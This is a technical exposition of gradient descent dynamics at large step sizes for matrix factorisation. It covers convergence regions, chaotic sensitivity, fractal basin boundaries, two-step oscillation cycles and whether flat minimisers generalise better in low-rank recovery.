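m′ = m(1 + ηyz + z²).

The factor that multiplies m is always positive when η|y| < 1, so a run never crosses the boundary. If a run converges, z = 0 in the limit, where the sharpness is (4 − m)/η.

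The table applies these equations to starting points (a, 0), with y = 1 and η = 0.5. The boundary crosses this axis at a = √7.5 ≈ 2.739, and stability limits the final sharpness to between 2 and 4.

| Start | Critical step size | Final sharpness at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2.00, 0) | 0.828 | 2.61 |
| (2.01, 0) | 0.823 | 2.59 |
| (2.70, 0) | 0.513 | 2.01 |
| (2.71, 0) | 0.509 | 2.39 |
| (2.72, 0) | 0.506 | 3.38 |
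| (2.725, 0) | 0.504 | 2.47 |
| (2.73, 0) | 0.503 | 2.19 |
| (2.74, 0) | 0.4996 | Diverges |

Shifting a by 0.01 hardly changes the final sharpness around a = 2, but around a = 2.7 it changes the sharpness by up to 1.2, in no consistent direction.

Liang and Montúfar prove that, arbitrarily close to any point on the boundary, there are starting points that converge to a minimiser of each possible sharpness, from the minimum 2|y| upwards. Other starting points, equally close, converge to minimisers with arbitrarily large imbalance or to the saddle at zero. They state the result in terms of the norm, but their proof uses the squared norm, which equals the sharpness at a minimiser.

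Most of these endpoints are unstable, so gradient descent reaches them from almost no starting point. A second theorem covers only the stable ones. For any interval of sharpness between 2|y| and 2/η, however short, a positive volume of starting points within ε of the boundary point converges to minimisers with sharpness in that interval. Gradient descent started at random in a small ball that straddles the boundary can therefore end at a minimiser of any stable sharpness.

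The theorem gives no probabilities. The volumes are positive but may be very unequal, and Liang and Montúfar leave the distribution of endpoints as an open question. In their numerical test, the final norm, final imbalance and number of steps needed varied widely among 640,000 starts from a small square across the boundary.

### How the update folds the parameter space

On the boundary m is zero, so the update reduces to z′ = z³ − 3z, with z between −2 and 2. Substituting z = 2cos θ gives z′ = 2cos 3θ, so each step triples the angle θ, and with it the difference in angle between two nearby starts on the boundary. Each step also folds the interval from −2 to 2 over itself three times, so every value strictly between the ends comes from three different values of z.

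Topological entropy measures this kind of complexity as the exponential growth rate of the number of runs of length N that an observer with limited precision could tell apart. On the boundary, each step triples an angle, which multiplies that number by about three, so the entropy there is log 3. The whole system includes the boundary, so its entropy is at least log 3. Gradient descent also has periodic orbits of every length.

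The folding extends beyond the boundary. The pair (u·v, S) describes a state, and Liang and Montúfar divide the states according to the scaled error:

- One update stretches the states with z below −1 over the entire set of states.
- It does the same to the states with z above 1.
- It stretches the states in between over at least all those with Q above 6/η, which include the boundary.

Every state near the boundary therefore has three predecessors.

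The proof of the sensitivity theorem works backwards from a chosen minimiser. Any minimiser has a predecessor with z below −1, which has another such predecessor, and so on. This backward chain converges to the boundary point with z = −2. For y = 1 and η = 0.5 that point is (√3, −√3), and gradient descent alternates forever between it and its mirror image (−√3, √3). The boundary starts that reach this point after finitely many steps are dense in the boundary, because repeated tripling sends a dense set of angles to the required one. Every small piece of the boundary therefore contains a start that reaches z = −2, and some start very near it lands on the backward chain instead and follows it forward to the chosen minimiser.

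Part of this carries over to other models. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for any network with polynomial activations and polynomial loss, including deep linear networks, the update is a covering map on each connected piece of the parameter space left after removing a null set. This holds for all but finitely many step sizes. A covering map may wrap its domain over its image several times. Chaos also requires a region that the update folds over itself, and they have not proved that one exists in general.

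### Where endpoints remain predictable

The theorems hold for every step size below 1/|y|. At η = 0.001 and y = 1, the entropy bound is still log 3, and runs that start near the boundary have endpoints just as sensitive to the starting point. But the boundary is then about 63 from the origin. An ordinary starting point is far from it, so gradient descent ends almost where gradient flow would. The entropy bound comes from runs on the boundary, which has measure zero, so it does not measure how unpredictable a typical run is.

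The same caution applies to another of their theorems, for the product of two numbers. If gradient descent from every start keeps a continuous function of the parameters within some tolerance of its starting value, that function varies by at most twice the tolerance over the whole plane, so only constants stay exactly fixed. The imbalance is nearly constant along small-step runs from ordinary starts, but it doesn't meet the theorem's condition because of starts near the distant boundary.

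Liang and Montúfar add that specifying the start more precisely cannot improve the prediction of the endpoint. This is true of starts on the boundary, but almost every start lies off it. If a run converges to a minimiser with sharpness below 2/η, runs from close enough starts end at nearly the same minimiser. For y close to zero, the precision required can be estimated roughly by assuming that the angle θ takes all values equally often. Near the boundary, the margin m then grows about 2.6-fold per step, while the gap between neighbouring runs triples. A start with a small margin m must therefore be specified to a precision of about m^1.14, which is only slightly finer than m.

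### A fractal boundary with an ℓ2 penalty

Without a penalty, the boundary is a smooth ellipse and only the endpoint is hard to predict. Practitioners often add an ℓ2 penalty, ½ρ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) with strength ρ, to keep the parameters small. The penalty also reduces the set of global minimisers. When ρ < |y|, they all have the same norm, and if u and v are scalars, only two remain.

Liang and Montúfar prove that even a small penalty makes the boundary self-similar, provided that ρ is at most 1/η − |y| and at most 1/(2η). In the plane of u·v and S, the boundary consists of three distorted copies of itself. Near the boundary, it then becomes hard to predict even whether gradient descent converges.

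The case y = 0 shows where the fine structure comes from. If u and v are orthogonal, the error is zero and each update only multiplies both vectors by 1 − ηρ, so they shrink to the minimiser at zero from any distance. Starting points that are nearly orthogonal behave the same way. The convergence region therefore has a thin spike that extends to infinity, and the threefold folding copies this spike at many scales. Liang and Montúfar observed the same shape for other targets.

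They measured the roughness of the boundary by its box-counting dimension D, defined so that the number of boxes of width ε needed to cover the boundary grows like ε^(−D) as ε shrinks. A smooth curve has D = 1. For y = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and η = 1, they estimated D = 1.249 on a grid of 2000 × 2000 states, using boxes from 1/4 to 1/256 wide. The boundary's self-similarity is proved, but this value of D is a fit to box widths that span less than a factor of 100.

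If we know the starting points only to within ε, the fraction whose outcome we predict wrongly shrinks as ε^(2−D), where D is the dimension of the boundary. Here the exponent is 0.751, so making ε ten times smaller reduces the errors about 5.6-fold, compared with tenfold for a smooth boundary.

That is mild compared with what happens in some nonlinear models. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, distinguish thin fractal boundaries, which have no volume, from riddled basins, in which every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome. They trained a network with four weights and tanh activations at η = 2.7 and recorded which of several outcomes each run approached. The exponent was 0.08, so halving the errors would take nearly four orders of magnitude more precision.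 The factorisation boundary, with an exponent of 0.751, is a thin fractal boundary.

With the penalty, a converging run ends at either the global minimiser nearest to its start or the one farthest from it. Infinitely many boundary points have, arbitrarily close to them, some starts that lead to the nearest minimiser and others that lead to the farthest. For almost every start, a step size below 8/(4ρ + Q) guarantees convergence, and one below 4/(4ρ + Q) guarantees convergence to the nearest minimiser.

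### Matrices with orthogonal starts

Liang and Montúfar's exact results for matrices cover special starting points. Rotate the problem so that the target M is diagonal, with entries y₁, y₂, …. The inner product of row i of U and row i of V must then equal yᵢ. Suppose that at the start, for every i, these two rows are orthogonal to every other row of U and of V. Gradient descent preserves this property, and each pair of rows evolves exactly as it would if the target were a single number. The critical step size for the whole problem is the smallest of the pairs' critical step sizes. The theorems on sensitivity and on fractal boundaries also hold.

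Such starts include multiples of the identity, which are common in theoretical work. For M = diag(4, 1) and the start U = 4I, V = ½I, the pair with target 4 has Q = 36.05 and critical step size 0.222, and the other pair has Q = 32 and critical step size 0.25. The matrix run therefore converges for step sizes up to 0.222.

Orthogonal starts have measure zero among all matrices, and a run from one can end at a minimiser that almost no ordinary run reaches. For the same M and η = 0.2, one perfect fit is U = diag(2.5, 0.4), V = diag(1.6, 2.5). Its two pairs of matching diagonal entries have sums of squares 8.81 and 6.41, both below 2/η = 10, so orthogonal runs that start nearby converge near it. But its sharpness is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, so it is unstable in the full space, where a small deviation that breaks the orthogonality grows by a factor of 1.5 per step.

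Liang and Montúfar have not determined in general whether the orthogonal set attracts or repels nearby runs. In their experiments, the chaotic behaviour persisted for general matrix starts and for longer chains, and they report similar scatter in a small ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. Moon shows that the boundary changes for matrices. Even for a rank-one target with single-column factors, a positive volume of starts outside the corresponding ellipsoid enter it after one step and then converge.

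### How the two views fit together

For the product of two numbers, a bound based on Q resolves much of the disagreement with the balancing view. At a minimiser the error is zero, so Q is twice the sharpness. Q falls along every converging run, and almost every such run ends at a stable minimiser. For almost every converging run, the final sharpness is therefore at most the smaller of Q₀/2 and 2/η, where Q₀ is the initial value of Q.

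The bound Q₀/2 is the smaller one when η < 4/Q₀, which is half of 8/Q₀. For starts near the origin, it nearly fixes the final sharpness, so the outcome is predictable. From (0.1, 0.3) with y = 1, Q₀ is 4.04, so the final sharpness lies between 2 and 2.02 at every step size below 1.

The balancing view is also provably right for step sizes below 4/Q₀. Every point with Q < 4/η has η|r| < 1. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r², which therefore stays between 0 and 1 throughout the run. The imbalance shrinks without changing sign, so the run ends no sharper than gradient flow would from the same start. The reduction in sharpness is usually modest, because gradient flow cannot end at a sharpness above Q₀/2 and so already reaches a stable endpoint.

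For step sizes between 4/Q₀ and 8/Q₀, Q₀ gives no information beyond the stability condition. Large reductions in sharpness happen in this range, because gradient flow's endpoint can be unstable only at step sizes above 4/Q₀. How far below 4 the sharpness ended was unpredictable, but every run in the table from the starts between (2.70, 0) and (2.73, 0) ended between 2.0 and 3.4, while gradient flow would end at about 7.6 to 7.7.

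Large steps can also lead to a sharper minimiser. With y = 1 and η = 0.5, gradient descent from (2.1, 2.3) ends at a sharpness of 3.18, whereas gradient flow would end at 2.19. The critical step size at this starting point is 0.519. The factors are nearly balanced at first, but the initial error is 3.83, so η|r| is 1.9, above √2. The first update, to about (−2.30, −1.72), therefore increases the size of the imbalance from 0.88 to 2.35, and the second increases it again.

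This agrees with what Kreisler and colleagues saw for products of several numbers. The sharpness that gradient flow would reach from the current point usually rose only in the first few steps, before the run entered the set where they prove that this sharpness can only fall.

The table summarises what holds for almost every start when η|y| < 1.

| Step size | Sharpness of gradient flow's endpoint | Result of gradient descent |
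|---|---|---|
| Below 4/Q₀ | At most Q₀/2, which is below 2/η | Converges, no sharper than gradient flow |
| Between 4/Q₀ and 8/Q₀ | Above 2/η | Converges, flatter than gradient flow |
| Between 4/Q₀ and 8/Q₀ | Below 2/η | Converges to sharpness at most 2/η, possibly sharper than gradient flow |
| Above 8/Q₀ | Any | Diverges |

Liang and Montúfar are therefore right that, near the critical step size, no bias towards flatness holds for every starting point. Their result is consistent with the balancing theorems, which assume smaller steps or restrict the starting points.

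### Minimisers with sharpness above 4/η

The formula also determines what happens after gradient descent leaves an unstable minimiser. Near a minimiser with sharpness s, Q is close to 2s, so the critical step size is close to 4/s if that is less than the other limit, 1/|y|.

If s is between 2/η and 4/η, all starting points near the minimiser lie inside the convergence region. Almost all of them converge to a flatter minimiser, because they cannot end at an unstable one. If s is above 4/η, all starting points near the minimiser lie outside the region, and almost all of them diverge.

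With y = 1 and η = 0.5, the two limits on sharpness are 4 and 8. On the upper branch of the hyperbola, runs that start near a minimiser with a between 1.93 and 2.81 move to flatter minimisers. Runs that start near one with larger a diverge. For example, the minimiser (3, ⅓) has sharpness 9.11. A run that starts near it, at (3, 0.34), has successive errors of about 0.02, −0.07, 0.25, −0.89, 3.0, −3.9, 5.9 and −18, and the next error exceeds 300.

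Instability therefore rules out the sharp minimiser as an endpoint, but training can recover and reach a flatter minimum only if the sharpness is also below 4/η. When the target is zero, Q is exactly 2S and the critical step size is 4/S. Lewkowycz and colleagues derived this limit, written as 4/λ₀, for very wide networks, and Liang and Montúfar's theorem shows that it is exact at any width.

For orthogonal starts in the matrix case, the limit of 4/η applies to the sum of squares of each pair of rows, not to the sharpness. For example, the fit U = diag(4, ½), V = diag(1, 2) of M = diag(4, 1) has sharpness 20, which is above 4/η ≈ 18.2 at η = 0.22. But its two pairs have sums of 17 and 4.25, both below 18.2, so almost all orthogonal starts near this fit converge. For general starts near an unstable matrix minimiser, the step size above which gradient descent diverges instead of escaping to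 a flatter fit is unknown. In the escape experiments of Kamber and Parhi, runs settled at a new minimiser except at very large step sizes, so some such limit exists.

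## What happens when every global minimiser is unstable

When η exceeds 1/σ₁, gradient descent converges to a global minimiser only from a null set of starting points. Runs from other starting points need not diverge. For example, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar plot a run on ½(1 − ab)² at η = 1.1 that never settles. Moon worked out where such runs go when a product of two numbers is fitted to a target y > 0 and η lies between 1/y and 2/y. The derivation below takes y = 1. For other positive targets, ηy replaces η, and a and b are measured in units of √y.

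### A state that rises at every step

The tool is the family of nested ellipses from the proof of the convergence region. There is one for each δ between 0 and 2, on which

δ(a² + b²) − δ²ab + δ² − 4 = 0.

Moon calls the δ of the ellipse through a point the state of that point, which equals 8/Q. The earlier proof that Q falls whenever δ > η and ab ≠ 1 also holds for η ≥ 1, so every step from such a point still raises the state.

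The starting points with state above η fill an ellipse with half-axes √(4/η + 2) along a = b and √(4/η − 2) along a = −b. At η = 1.1 the half-axes are 2.37 and 1.28. Gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point outside this ellipse, by the same argument as for smaller steps.

Inside the ellipse the state keeps rising but cannot exceed 2, so it has a limit. If that limit is below 2, the error ab − 1 must tend to zero because the increases do, and the run converges to one of the four minimisers on the limiting ellipse. All four are unstable, so this happens only from a null set of starts. For almost every start in the region, the state therefore tends to 2.

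As δ approaches 2, the left-hand side of the ellipse equation approaches 2(a − b)², so only balanced points lie inside every ellipse. At a = b the left-hand side is (2 − δ)(δa² − 2 − δ), which is at most zero when a² ≤ 1 + 2/δ. The ellipses therefore shrink to the segment a = b with a² ≤ 2. A point with state δ has imbalance at most (2/δ)√(4 − δ²), which tends to zero as δ approaches 2.

The table follows a run at η = 1.1 from (1.5, 0.6).

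| Step | ab | Imbalance a² − b² | State δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 1.452 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.87 | 1.455 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.78 | 1.463 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.539 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.65 | 1.624 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −0.30 | 1.974 |
| 6 | 1.26 | −0.24 | 1.985 |
| 7 | 0.64 | −0.22 | 1.987 |
| 8 | 1.25 | −0.18 | 1.991 |

The error grows for four steps, which removes most of the imbalance. After that, ab alternates between one value above the target and one below it.

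### The two-step cycle

On the balanced line, with s = a² = ab, one update multiplies a by k = 1 + η − ηs. The product therefore follows the map

s → s(1 + η − ηs)².

The map has two fixed points between 0 and 2: s = 0, the saddle, and s = 1, the flattest minimiser. The map's slope at s = 1 is 1 − 2η, which is below −1 when η > 1, so nearby values oscillate away from s = 1.

In a cycle of two steps, the multiplier must be k at one point and 1/k at the other, so that a returns to its starting value. Substituting s = (1 + η − k)/η into this condition gives

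k + 1/k = 1 + η.

A solution other than k = 1 exists only when η > 1. The two products in the cycle are then

s = (1 + η ± √((η − 1)(η + 3))) / (2η).

At η = 1.1 they are 1.246 and 0.663, so a alternates between 1.116 and 0.815 and the loss between 0.030 and 0.057.

At each point of the cycle ηsk = 1, so the slope of the map is k² − 2. Over two steps the slope is (k² − 2)(1/k² − 2) = 9 − 2(1 + η)². This lies between −1 and 1 exactly when (1 + η)² is between 4 and 5, so the cycle attracts nearby values of s for 1 < η < √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. At η = 1.1 the two-step slope is 0.18, so a small deviation along the line shrinks more than fivefold every two steps.

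The imbalance shrinks more slowly. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which equals k(2 − k) on the cycle. Over two steps the factors multiply to 3 − 2η, so at η = 1.1 the imbalance shrinks by a fifth every two steps.

At a balanced point with s above ½, the sharpness is 3s − 1, so it also alternates. At η = 1.1 its two values are 2.74 and 0.99, one above and one below 2/η = 1.82.

Chen and Bruna had already proved convergence to this cycle for η up to about 1.121, for runs in which both numbers stay positive.

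### From the line to nearby runs

A run that approaches the segment without reaching it follows the one-variable map only approximately, and small errors could in principle add up. Moon handles this by studying the run's limit set, the points it keeps returning arbitrarily close to. By a general theorem, one can travel between any two points of a limit set by repeating the update with arbitrarily small jumps between steps, without leaving the set.

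For η between 1 and √5 − 1, the only subsets of the segment with this property are the origin, each of the two balanced minimisers, and two copies of the cycle, one with positive a and one with negative a. The origin and the minimisers are unstable, so almost every run in the region ends in one of the cycles.

This classification requires that the map has no cycles longer than two steps. Moon proves that every cycle other than the two-step one repels, so a four-step cycle cannot appear or vanish as η varies within the range. There is none at η = 1.1, by exact computation, so there is none anywhere in the range. By Sharkovsky's theorem on the periods of one-variable maps, a cycle of any other length above two would imply a four-step cycle, so those are ruled out too.

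### Larger steps

The state argument works for every η between 1 and 2, so runs in the region still approach the balanced segment when η exceeds √5 − 1, but their motion along it becomes more complicated. In Chen and Bruna's matrix experiments, runs settled into a two-step cycle for ησ₁ between 1 and 1.23 and a four-step cycle between 1.23 and 1.28, and were irregular above 1.28. The change from a two-step to a four-step cycle occurs close to Moon's limit of 1.236.

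At η = 2, substituting a = √2 cos θ turns the update on the line into a′ = −√2 cos 3θ. The same angle tripling produces chaos on the boundary of the convergence region for smaller steps, but at η = 2 that region has shrunk to the segment itself. For η ≥ 2, every point off the segment has a state below η, so the state falls at each step and almost every run diverges.

### Rank-one matrices

Moon extends the result to a matrix M of rank one fitted by single-column factors u and v. Let a and b be the components of u and v along the singular vectors of M, and let S = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². The result covers step sizes between 1/σ₁ and 2/σ₁ and almost every start with

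S − ησ₁ab < 4/η − ησ₁².

From these starts, the components of u and v outside the singular directions tend to zero, and a and b become equal. If ησ₁ is also below √5 − 1, the run converges to the two-step cycle. As with smaller steps, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The proof fails when M has several equal leading singular values and the factors have only one column, so they can only approximate M. In Moon's experiments on such targets, runs with η above 1/σ₁ appeared to diverge.

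### When only some directions are unstable

For a larger matrix, a step size above 1/σ₁ makes every minimiser unstable, but not in every direction. For example, when M = diag(4, 1), the threshold is 0.25, and η = 0.3 exceeds it. If U and V start diagonal, they stay diagonal, and the two diagonal entries of the product evolve as separate scalar problems. This is a case of the decoupling that Liang and Montúfar use.

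- The entry with target 4 has ησ = 1.2, so it enters a cycle and alternates between about 5.19 and 2.14.
- The entry with target 1 has ησ = 0.3, so it converges to 1 from any start inside its own convergence region.

The loss therefore alternates between 0.71 and 1.73, and all of it comes from the entry with target 4.

Diagonal starts form a null set, so one must check whether small off-diagonal entries grow. Let U = V = diag(p, q), with errors r₁ = p² − σ₁ and r₂ = q² − σ₂. To first order, the differences d = U₁₂ − V₁₂ and D = V₂₁ − U₂₁ follow

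d′ = (1 + ηr₁ − ηq²)d − ηpqD,
D′ = −ηpqd + (1 + ηr₂ − ηp²)D.

Suppose p² is on the two-step cycle and q² = σ₂. Write t₁ = ησ₁ and t₂ = ησ₂. Multiplying the matrices for the two steps gives a pair of multipliers whose product is

1 − (2 − t₁ − t₂)(2t₁ + t₂ − 1).

Both multipliers are smaller than 1 in absolute value exactly when t₁ + t₂ < 2, that is, when η(σ₁ + σ₂) < 2. In the example this sum is 1.5 and the product of the multipliers is 0.15, so d and D decay to zero. The sums U₁₂ + V₁₂ and U₂₁ + V₂₁ contribute two more multipliers. One equals 1 and corresponds to rotating both factors together, which leaves UVᵀ unchanged. The other is 1 − (1 + t₂)(t₁ − t₂) = −0.17. The partial oscillation therefore persists under small deviations from the diagonal start.

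Chen and Bruna found the same condition by experiment but did not prove it. They varied the step size and the second singular value, and runs from generic starts stayed finite if η(σ₁ + σ₂) was below 2 and diverged if it was above 2. The calculation above accounts for this boundary when the second pair of entries is balanced.

The condition requires η to lie between 1/σ₁ and 2/(σ₁ + σ₂). This interval is narrow when the two largest singular values are close and empty when they are equal.

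Suppose two singular values oscillate together, with p² and q² both on two-step cycles, and let k₁ and k₂ be their multipliers at one of the two steps. Let g = 2η(σ₁ + σ₂) − 2 and e = k₁k₂ + 1/(k₁k₂) − g. Over two steps, the multipliers for d and D have sum 2 + 2e and product 1 − ge. If e is positive, one multiplier is above 1, and if e is negative, their product is above 1, so a small deviation grows in both cases. With two factors, except possibly when e = 0, a joint oscillation therefore persists only from starts that keep the singular directions exactly separate.

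### Deeper chains

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies products of L square matrices, assuming that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers stay aligned with each other and with the target. Each singular value of the product then evolves as a product of L numbers. Initialisations that satisfy this assumption include setting every layer to αI, a small multiple of the identity, and setting the last layer to zero and the others to αI.

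Let Sₚ = Lσₚ^(2−2/L), where σₚ is the p-th singular value of the target. Sₚ is the smallest sharpness of any global minimiser when the target's largest singular value is σₚ. Their main theorem covers step sizes above 2/Sₚ and below both 2/Sₚ₊₁ and 4√2/Sₚ. At these step sizes, the p largest singular values of the product oscillate with period two around their targets, while the others stay at theirs. A larger step makes more singular values oscillate.

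If ρ is the common singular value of the layers at one point of the cycle and k the factor by which the next step multiplies it, the cycle satisfies

σ = ρ^L (1 + k^(2L−1)) / (1 + k^(L−1)), with k = 1 + η(σ − ρ^L)ρ^(L−2).

The March 2025 version has an extra factor L in front of η in k. With that factor, the oscillation would start at 2/(LSₚ), which contradicts the paper's own threshold.

The theorem is best read as showing only that these cycles exist. For two factors and p = 1, it covers step sizes up to 2√2/σ₁ ≈ 2.83/σ₁ if σ₂ is small enough, but the two-step cycle stops attracting nearby iterates at 1.236/σ₁. At larger steps, Ghosh and colleagues' plot for a three-layer network shows the singular values and Hessian eigenvalues going through repeated period doubling into chaos.

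Their main experiment fits a 50 × 50 target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, using three layers and α = 0.01. The formula gives step-size thresholds of about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. As predicted, one more singular value oscillated above each threshold, and the amplitude grew with the step size. In the lowest range, the second singular value also oscillated at first, then settled. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the step was too large for the unbalanced minimisers the run reached first, but not for a balanced one.

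They also prove that, for small enough α and step sizes between 2/Sₚ and 2√2/Sₚ, the gap between the last layer's squared p-th singular value and those of the other layers never widens. The proof guarantees a strict decrease only at steps where the product is below its target. An oscillating run keeps returning below the target, so they conclude that the gap tends to zero, and their experiments support this.

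All of this depends on the alignment. For two factors, the calculation above shows that small misalignments destroy a joint oscillation of several singular values, but it does not cover three or more layers.

### Cutting the step size afterwards

An oscillating run never fits the target, but it removes imbalance, so starting with a step size above the threshold and reducing it later may lead to a flat minimiser, as Ghosh and colleagues propose. Chen and Bruna remark that once a matrix factorisation run has reached the cycle, cutting η below 1/σ₁ leads to a perfect fit in which both factors have the same largest singular value.

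For a run exactly on the balanced segment, the claim follows from Moon's analysis of the one-variable map. With y = 1 and a new step size η′ < 1, the map has no two-step cycle, and every run starting with 0 < s ≤ 2 converges to s = 1, the flattest minimiser.

Two of Moon's lemmas extend this to runs that are only near the segment. If the state rises at one step size, it also rises at any smaller one, because the shorter step ends on the line between the current point and the end of the longer step, and the ellipse is convex. The state therefore keeps rising after the step size is cut. A minimiser with state δ has sharpness 4/δ. So for almost every start, if the state is δ when the step size drops below 1, the run converges to a minimiser with sharpness at most 4/δ.

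In the run tabulated above, the state after step 5 is 1.974, so cutting the step size at that point guarantees a final sharpness of at most 2.03. Cutting it to η′ = 0.5 gives a final sharpness of 2.02, and the lowest possible is 2. Using η = 0.5 throughout from the same start gives 2.75.

A small imbalance c leaves the final sharpness about c²/4 above the minimum. Waiting longer reduces this excess, which near the cycle is multiplied by (3 − 2η)² every two steps, or 0.64 at η = 1.1. The same bound, multiplied by σ₁, holds for rank-one matrices with single-column factors, because Moon's lemmas cover that case too.

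For general matrices the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a run on M = diag(4, 1) at η = 0.3 is exactly on the cycle, with the entry of target 1 fitted as t · 1/t for some t between ½ and 2. If the step size is then cut to any η′ below 0.25, the run converges to U = diag(2, t), V = diag(2, 1/t), which has the least possible sharpness, 8. This minimiser is stable at η′, so every run close enough to the cycle at the moment of the cut ends close to the minimiser. The argument relies on continuity, so it doesn't give an estimate of how close to the cycle a run must be.

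The endpoint is balanced only if t = 1 or −1, because oscillation at the top singular value does not change how the smaller singular value is split between the factors.

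## Whether the minimisers that remain generalise better

Large steps rule out sharp minimisers, but for the losses treated so far this changes only which parameters gradient descent can end at. The model's predictions stay the same because every global minimiser of ½‖UVᵀ − M‖² has the same product, UVᵀ = M. The flat minimisers that remain therefore generalise no better than the sharp ones, meaning they predict no better on data outside the training set, although many researchers expect flat minimisers to do so.

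The same is true when the data are noisy. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) points out that if M is a low-rank matrix plus measurement errors, every global minimiser reproduces the errors exactly.

Minimisers can make different predictions only if the data don't fully determine the product of the factors. In matrix sensing, the data are a limited number of linear measurements of M, each a weighted sum of its entries, so many products fit the data perfectly. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement is a single entry. If every factorisation of a product has sharpness above 2/η, no stable minimiser has that product.

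### One observation and two features

Suppose a model with four parameters predicts u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ from features x₁ and x₂, and is trained on one example, x = (1, 2) with target 1. If βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, the perfect fits are the parameter settings with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1.

The gradient of the prediction with respect to (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) is (v₁, u₁, 2v₂, 2u₂). With a single example, the Hessian at a perfect fit has one nonzero eigenvalue, the squared length of this gradient:

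u₁² + v₁² + 4(u₂² + v₂²).

For a given β, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is smallest when |uᵢ| = |vᵢ|, where it equals 2(|β₁| + 4|β₂|). At η = 0.8 the stability limit 2/η is 2.5, so β has a stable parametrisation only if |β₁| + 4|β₂| ≤ 1.25. Together with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1, this restricts β₁ to between 0.75 and about 1.08.

The excluded solutions include (0, ½), which has the smallest ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + |β₂|, of all perfect fits. Statisticians often minimise this norm to find predictors with few nonzero coefficients. The flattest solution, (1, 0), is just as sparse but uses the other feature.

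Whether excluding the unstable minimisers improves generalisation depends on the true coefficients. If new inputs have independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error of the prediction is the squared distance between β and the true coefficients. The table compares five perfect fits.

| Perfect fit | β | Least sharpness | Error if the truth is (0, ½) | Error if the truth is (1, 0) |
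|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ1 norm | (0, 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Gradient flow from a small start | (0.07, 0.47) | 3.86 | 0.006 | 1.09 |
| Smallest sum of squares of β | (0.2, 0.4) | 3.6 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gradient descent from the same small start, η = 0.8 | (0.78, 0.11) | 2.43 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Flattest | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |

If the truth is (0, ½), every solution that is stable at η = 0.8 has an error of at least 0.70, while predicting zero for every input would give an error of 0.25. If the truth is (1, 0), every solution that is stable at η = 0.8 has an error below 0.08.

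The two runs in the table start with all four parameters at 0.1. Since uᵢ = vᵢ at the start, this remains true throughout, so one can write a for u₁ and b for u₂. With error r = a² + 2b² − 1, one step multiplies a by 1 − ηr and b by 1 − 2ηr. The ratio b/a² is therefore multiplied by

1 − (ηr)²/(1 − ηr)².

Gradient flow keeps the ratio b/a² at its starting value, 10. The second feature is larger, so b grows faster than a and supplies most of the fit. Gradient descent at η = 0.8 cannot settle at the minimiser that gradient flow reaches. Its error keeps changing sign, and each oscillation lowers b/a², which moves the fit from the second feature to the first. The ratio ends near 0.42. Both runs fit the training example perfectly, and the step size alone determines which feature the model relies on.

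### Flat minimisers and low-rank recovery

Several theorems show that flat minimisers can recover a low-rank matrix from few measurements. In these theorems, flatness is measured by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, rather than by the largest eigenvalue.

Ding and colleagues use a trace that weights the two factors according to their dimensions. At a perfect fit, this trace is proportional to ‖D₁U‖² + ‖D₂V‖², where D₁ and D₂ depend only on the measurements. The smallest value of this sum over all factorisations of a given product X is twice the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and minimising it is a standard way to find low-rank matrices. If D₁ and D₂ are close to the identity, the flattest fits nearly minimise the nuclear norm of X.

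The proof then relies on the restricted isometry property, which requires the average squared measurement of every low-rank matrix X to be close to ‖X‖². Measurements with independent Gaussian weights have this property with high probability once there are enough of them. For a d₁ × d₂ matrix M of rank r, Ding and colleagues show that a number of measurements proportional to r(d₁ + d₂) is enough for every flattest fit to equal M exactly. A 1000 × 1000 matrix of rank 2 has a million entries, but r(d₁ + d₂) is 4,000. They prove similar results for two other problems: separating a low-rank matrix from sparse errors, and training a network with one hidden layer and quadratic activations.

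Ding and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for matrix completion than for matrix sensing. If each entry is observed with probability p, the flattest fits are within a fraction γ of M in nuclear norm when p is at least of order (1/γ)√(r log d₁ / d₂), where r is the rank of M and d₁ ≥ d₂ are its dimensions. Nuclear norm minimisation recovers M exactly from fewer entries, with p of order r log d₁ / d₂ up to a factor that depends on r and on how evenly M's weight is spread over its entries. In experiments on random rank-2 matrices, flat solutions recovered M about as often as nuclear norm minimisation did, in both completion and sensing. Ding and colleagues computed the flat solutions by convex optimisation, so the experiments do not test whether gradient descent finds them.

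Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the result to products of L matrices. Suppose the measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property for rank-one matrices with error δ. The least trace among all chains with product X is then, within a factor of 1 ± δ,

L(d₀d_L)^(1/L) × (nuclear norm of X)^(2−2/L),

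where d₀ and d_L are the dimensions of X. This increases with the nuclear norm at every depth, so the flattest chains approximately minimise it whatever L is.

With n Gaussian measurements, where n is at least of order r(d₀ + d_L), they bound the squared error of the flattest fit by a constant times

((d₀ + d_L)/n) × (nuclear norm of M)² × log³n.

The perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared entries generalises much worse. Its expected error is (1 − n/(d₀d_L))‖M‖², which is small only when n is close to the number of entries.

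The experiments trained chains of 2, 3, 5 and 10 factors on 600 measurements of a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3. Each step used a random batch of 50 measurements with random noise added to the targets, a method that earlier theory had shown to reduce the trace. The trace and the nuclear norm fell together, and the test loss dropped sharply. Training on batches without the added noise ended at a much higher test loss.

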